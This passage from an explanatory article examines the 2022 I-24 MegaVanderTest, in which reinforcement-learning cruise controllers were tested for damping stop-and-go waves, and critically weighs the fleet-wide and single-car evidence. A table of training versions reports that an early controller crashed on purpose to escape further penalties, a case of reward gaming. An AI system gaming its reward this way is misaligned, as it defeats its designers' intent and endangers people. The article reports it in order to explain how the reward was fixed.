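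None of these trials put a learned controller on a ring with people driving the other cars. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the project from hand-designed controllers on the Arizona ring to a learned controller that reproduced the result in simulation, and then to real highways. That sequence does not include an experiment comparing both kinds of controller in the same controlled setting.

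Researchers are still working to account for the differences between simulated and real cars. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) includes a task in which a learned controller drives the third car in a line and must damp the first car's speed changes. The controlled car's mass, air resistance, engine response and tyre grip affect how it carries out a command. Ring simulations usually leave these out and let the car reach the requested acceleration at once.

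### The Interstate 24 test

The 100-car test, called the MegaVanderTest, ran from 14 to 18 November 2022 during the morning rush hour. According to Lee and colleagues, the fleet consisted of Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. Most of the cars were Nissans, which ran the learned controller. The Toyotas ran other controllers, including a hand-designed one that gave the clearest result for a single car.

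The system had two layers. A central program called the Speed Planner suggested a target speed for each stretch of road and sent it to the cars over the mobile phone network. It combined reports that the cars sent every second with data from the traffic information company INRIX. INRIX averaged its data across all lanes over stretches of about half a mile, and the data arrived roughly three minutes late. A wave moving at 20 km/h travels a kilometre in that time, so the planner also had to estimate how the traffic had moved since.

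Engineers built most of the planner from traffic models and conventional optimisation, although one module used reinforcement learning to evaluate candidate speed profiles. The second layer was the controller in each car.

The learned controller in the Nissans differed in an important way from those on simulated rings. It didn't receive the gap or the leader's speed, because the team couldn't get these data from every type of car. It received:

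- the car's own speed and its recent accelerations
- the planner's target speed and longest recommended gap
- a yes-or-no signal for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 m ahead
- the current settings of the car's adaptive cruise control

At lower speeds, the controller also received the target speeds for points 200, 500 and 1,000 m ahead. It then set the maximum speed on the factory-fitted cruise control and chose one of three following distances, which corresponded to time gaps of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds. To leave a gap longer than these, it had to set a speed below that of the traffic ahead.

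The cruise control still used its own radar to follow the vehicle ahead and brake, so the network could act on the brakes only through the car-maker's safety system. This made control less precise.

### Why the first versions failed

The team trained its controllers in the one-lane simulator based on recorded drives on Interstate 24. A lead car replayed a recording, the automated car followed it, and 24 simulated drivers followed the automated car. The team used Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small.

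Jang and colleagues list five successive versions, which is unusually frank for a paper on a deployed controller:

| Version | Main change | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for the car's own fuel saving and gentle acceleration | Crashed on purpose to escape further penalties, and left very large gaps |
| 2 | Penalty for gaps that were too short or too long | Still crashed, and most versions increased fuel use |
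| 3 | Reward for the fuel saving of the car and the 24 behind it, with a longer time horizon | No crashes, but stayed as far back as the rules allowed |
| 4 | Small penalty on the gap, and target speeds from the planner | Reasonable gaps, fuel economy up 23% |
| 5 | Cruise-control settings in place of accelerations, and no data on the gap | Reasonable gaps, fuel economy up 23% |

In version 2, even the controllers that saved fuel for their own car didn't reduce the whole line's total fuel use. Yan and colleagues' selfish reward was enough on the single-lane ring, but on an open road a car can save fuel without helping anyone behind it, so the reward has to account for those drivers explicitly. Version 3 changed the observations and the time horizon as well as the reward, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

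The deployed version used one network at speeds below 60 mph and another at higher speeds, because the low-speed network slowed free-flowing traffic by 28% or more in simulation.

In a simulated wave with 4% of vehicles automated, the combination cut fuel use per mile by 17 to 23%, depending on the version of the speed planner. Throughput rose by 2 to 3%, and average speed fell by about 2%. Microaccel, the team's best non-learned candidate, saved 12 to 15% in the same test. In another simulation of congested Interstate 24 traffic, the learned controller raised fuel economy by 9.1%. The benefit thus depends heavily on which recording the lead car replays.

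The team also trained a network to copy a hand-designed controller that used information about traffic further ahead. The copy used only what one car could sense, and it saved 14.5% of energy on average over ten scenarios, compared with 16.6% for the original. The team did not use the copy in the test.

### Safeguards and a difficult week

A trained person steered every car. Of 702 applicants, 170 completed the training, and about 100 were on the road at a time. The software let the learned controller act only on the westbound side of the highway, where the morning jams form.

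After complaints from drivers, the team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. On the first day, the setting in some test cars jumped to 59 mph while the cars were standing still, which showed that limits were needed.

Other faults came from parts that a ring simulation doesn't have. An early method detected the direction of travel by checking whether the car's latitude was increasing. In stationary traffic, small GPS errors made it look as though the car had turned round. The final method compared the last ten positions with a map of the road and decided the direction by a vote.

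| Day | What most of the fleet did | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ran factory cruise control | Planner sent only default values to the five test cars |
| Tuesday | Stayed off the road because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | Ran the learned controller | Planner offline for about ten minutes, direction errors |
| Thursday | Ran the learned controller | Planner slow or not responding |
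| Friday | Ran the learned controller | None listed |

The whole system worked as intended for the full session only on Friday. Jang and colleagues report 100 Nissans that day, but Lee and colleagues' total of 100 includes the other makes, so the number of Nissans was probably a little lower.

### Smoother traffic behind the cars

The I-24 MOTION system has 276 cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway, and its software turned their video into about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Many tracks show only part of a journey because the software loses cars under bridges and between cameras. The average track lasts 18 seconds and covers 311 m.

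To estimate the controllers' effect, Jang and colleagues sorted the readings from Wednesday to Friday by how far each vehicle was behind the nearest active controlled car. Speed variation and fuel use per second were lowest close behind such a car and rose steadily with distance.

Average speed also rose with distance from the controlled cars, so both figures could be lower near those cars because traffic there was slower. Fuel per kilometre and the spread of speeds as a share of the average speed would have been more informative.

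The comparison can also produce this pattern without any smoothing. If 2% of the cars in a lane are controlled, there is one about every 830 m in slow traffic with 60 cars per kilometre, and one every 2,500 m in fast traffic with 20 cars per kilometre. A car chosen from just behind a controlled one is therefore more likely to be in slow traffic, even if the controller does nothing. Repeating the calculation with randomly chosen ordinary cars in place of the controlled ones would show how much of the pattern comes from density alone.

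A second calculation avoids part of this problem by excluding traffic faster than 23 m/s. For Friday between 7 and 8 am, the team compared the scatter of speeds and accelerations up to 300 m behind a controlled car with the scatter from 300 to 600 m behind. They measured scatter by the determinant of the data's covariance matrix, which was 10.23 in the nearer zone and 14.40 in the further one. The determinant grows with the square of the area that the points cover, so the area was about 16% smaller in the nearer zone. This is the best evidence in the article that the learned controller smoothed real traffic, though density may still have differed between the zones.

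The team also compared whole days. Speeds varied less on Friday, with the learned controller, than on Monday, with factory cruise control, or on Tuesday. But Tuesday's weather was bad, and Friday's rush hour may differ from Monday's in any week. The team counts Tuesday as a day without automated cars, although the article's timetable lists eight test cars with the learned controller that day. They reject comparisons between days as a way to measure energy savings and describe their findings as preliminary.

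In November 2022, Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* quoted Seibold's prediction that such cars would "significantly reduce fuel consumption" for everyone on the road. The published measurements don't include a percentage fuel saving for the real highway. The savings of 9 to 23% in the journal version, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtle and colleagues, 2025), all come from simulation.

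### One hand-designed car in one wave

The most striking result from the week involved a single Toyota with a hand-designed controller. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed it through one wave on the Wednesday, in the third of four lanes. Each moment, the controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

- one that kept the car slow enough to stop if its leader braked as hard as possible
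- one that moved its speed towards a target
- one that responded early and gently to the leader's braking

The controller took its target speed from the Speed Planner or, without a connection, from the leader's average speed over roughly the time between waves. If the gap grew too long, the controller added a little speed to catch up. The PI controller in Arizona used a similar idea but averaged the car's own speed instead of the leader's.

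The radar stopped detecting the leader several times. When this happened, the controller used the last measured gap and slowly increased that value. Treating the road as empty would have made the car accelerate, while keeping the value fixed could have left it crawling indefinitely.

For part of the wave, the car held a steady speed while traffic ahead stopped and started, and the cars behind drove steadily too. The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² over the 1,400 m ahead of the car and 52% lower, at 9.4 m²/s², over the 400 m behind it. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, was 31% lower.

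Those two distances are unequal, but the paper also gives results for other combinations. With the same distance on both sides, the effect fades as follows:

| Distance ahead and behind (m) | Change in variance behind the car |
|---|---|
| 200 | −74% |
| 400 | −66% |
| 600 | −62% |
| 800 | −46% |
| 1,000 | −23% |
| 1,200 | −10% |
| 1,400 | +5% |

The waves began to reappear about 600 m behind the car, as they should if human drivers amplify any remaining disturbance. On a ring, the damped traffic would have reached the controlled car again long before that. On this highway, where controlled cars were expected to make up 1 to 3% of traffic, the next one could have been too far back to damp the wave while it was small.

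This comparison is cleaner than the one for the whole fleet, because the traffic ahead and behind met the same wave on the same morning. Hayat and colleagues also found that the wave continued through the whole stretch in the leftmost lane, which had no automated car. If the wave had died out by itself, it would probably have faded in both lanes.

This result comes from only one wave. More than 80 cars with the learned controller were also on the road that day, and some may have affected the traffic being compared. The car's system could engage only above 20 mph. When it disengaged in slow traffic, the driver followed its commands by hand while a researcher in the passenger seat read them from a screen, so a person may have produced part of the smoothing. The result is not evidence about learned controllers beyond showing that one well-driven car can have a visible effect on a real highway.

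### Getting a fair comparison on a highway

Unlike a ring, a highway has new drivers every few minutes, and demand rises and falls during the morning. A test with the controller on from 7 to 8 and off from 8 to 9 would mostly measure how traffic differs between those hours, rather than the effect of the controller.

A better design would keep the cars on the road and switch the whole fleet between the learned controller and factory cruise control at random times. The drivers, the share of equipped cars and the weather would then be similar in both conditions. This comparison would also be more practical than one with human driving, since many cars already have cruise control.

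The drawback is the small number of comparisons. A wave moving at 20 km/h takes about 20 minutes to cross the 4.2 miles of cameras, so the first 20 minutes of data after each switch would be unusable because they would still contain waves from before it. If the next 20 minutes were usable, a two-hour rush would give three periods, or 15 in a week without rain or server faults. That might be enough to detect a large effect but probably not a saving of a few per cent.

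Field work continued in autumn 2025 with numerous experiments, in which Bunting, the trained driver from Arizona, took part. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) is based on that work. More weeks of data would help, but only if the experimenters choose the switching times in advance. Otherwise, extra data will give a more precise estimate of the differences between days without separating them from the controller's effect.
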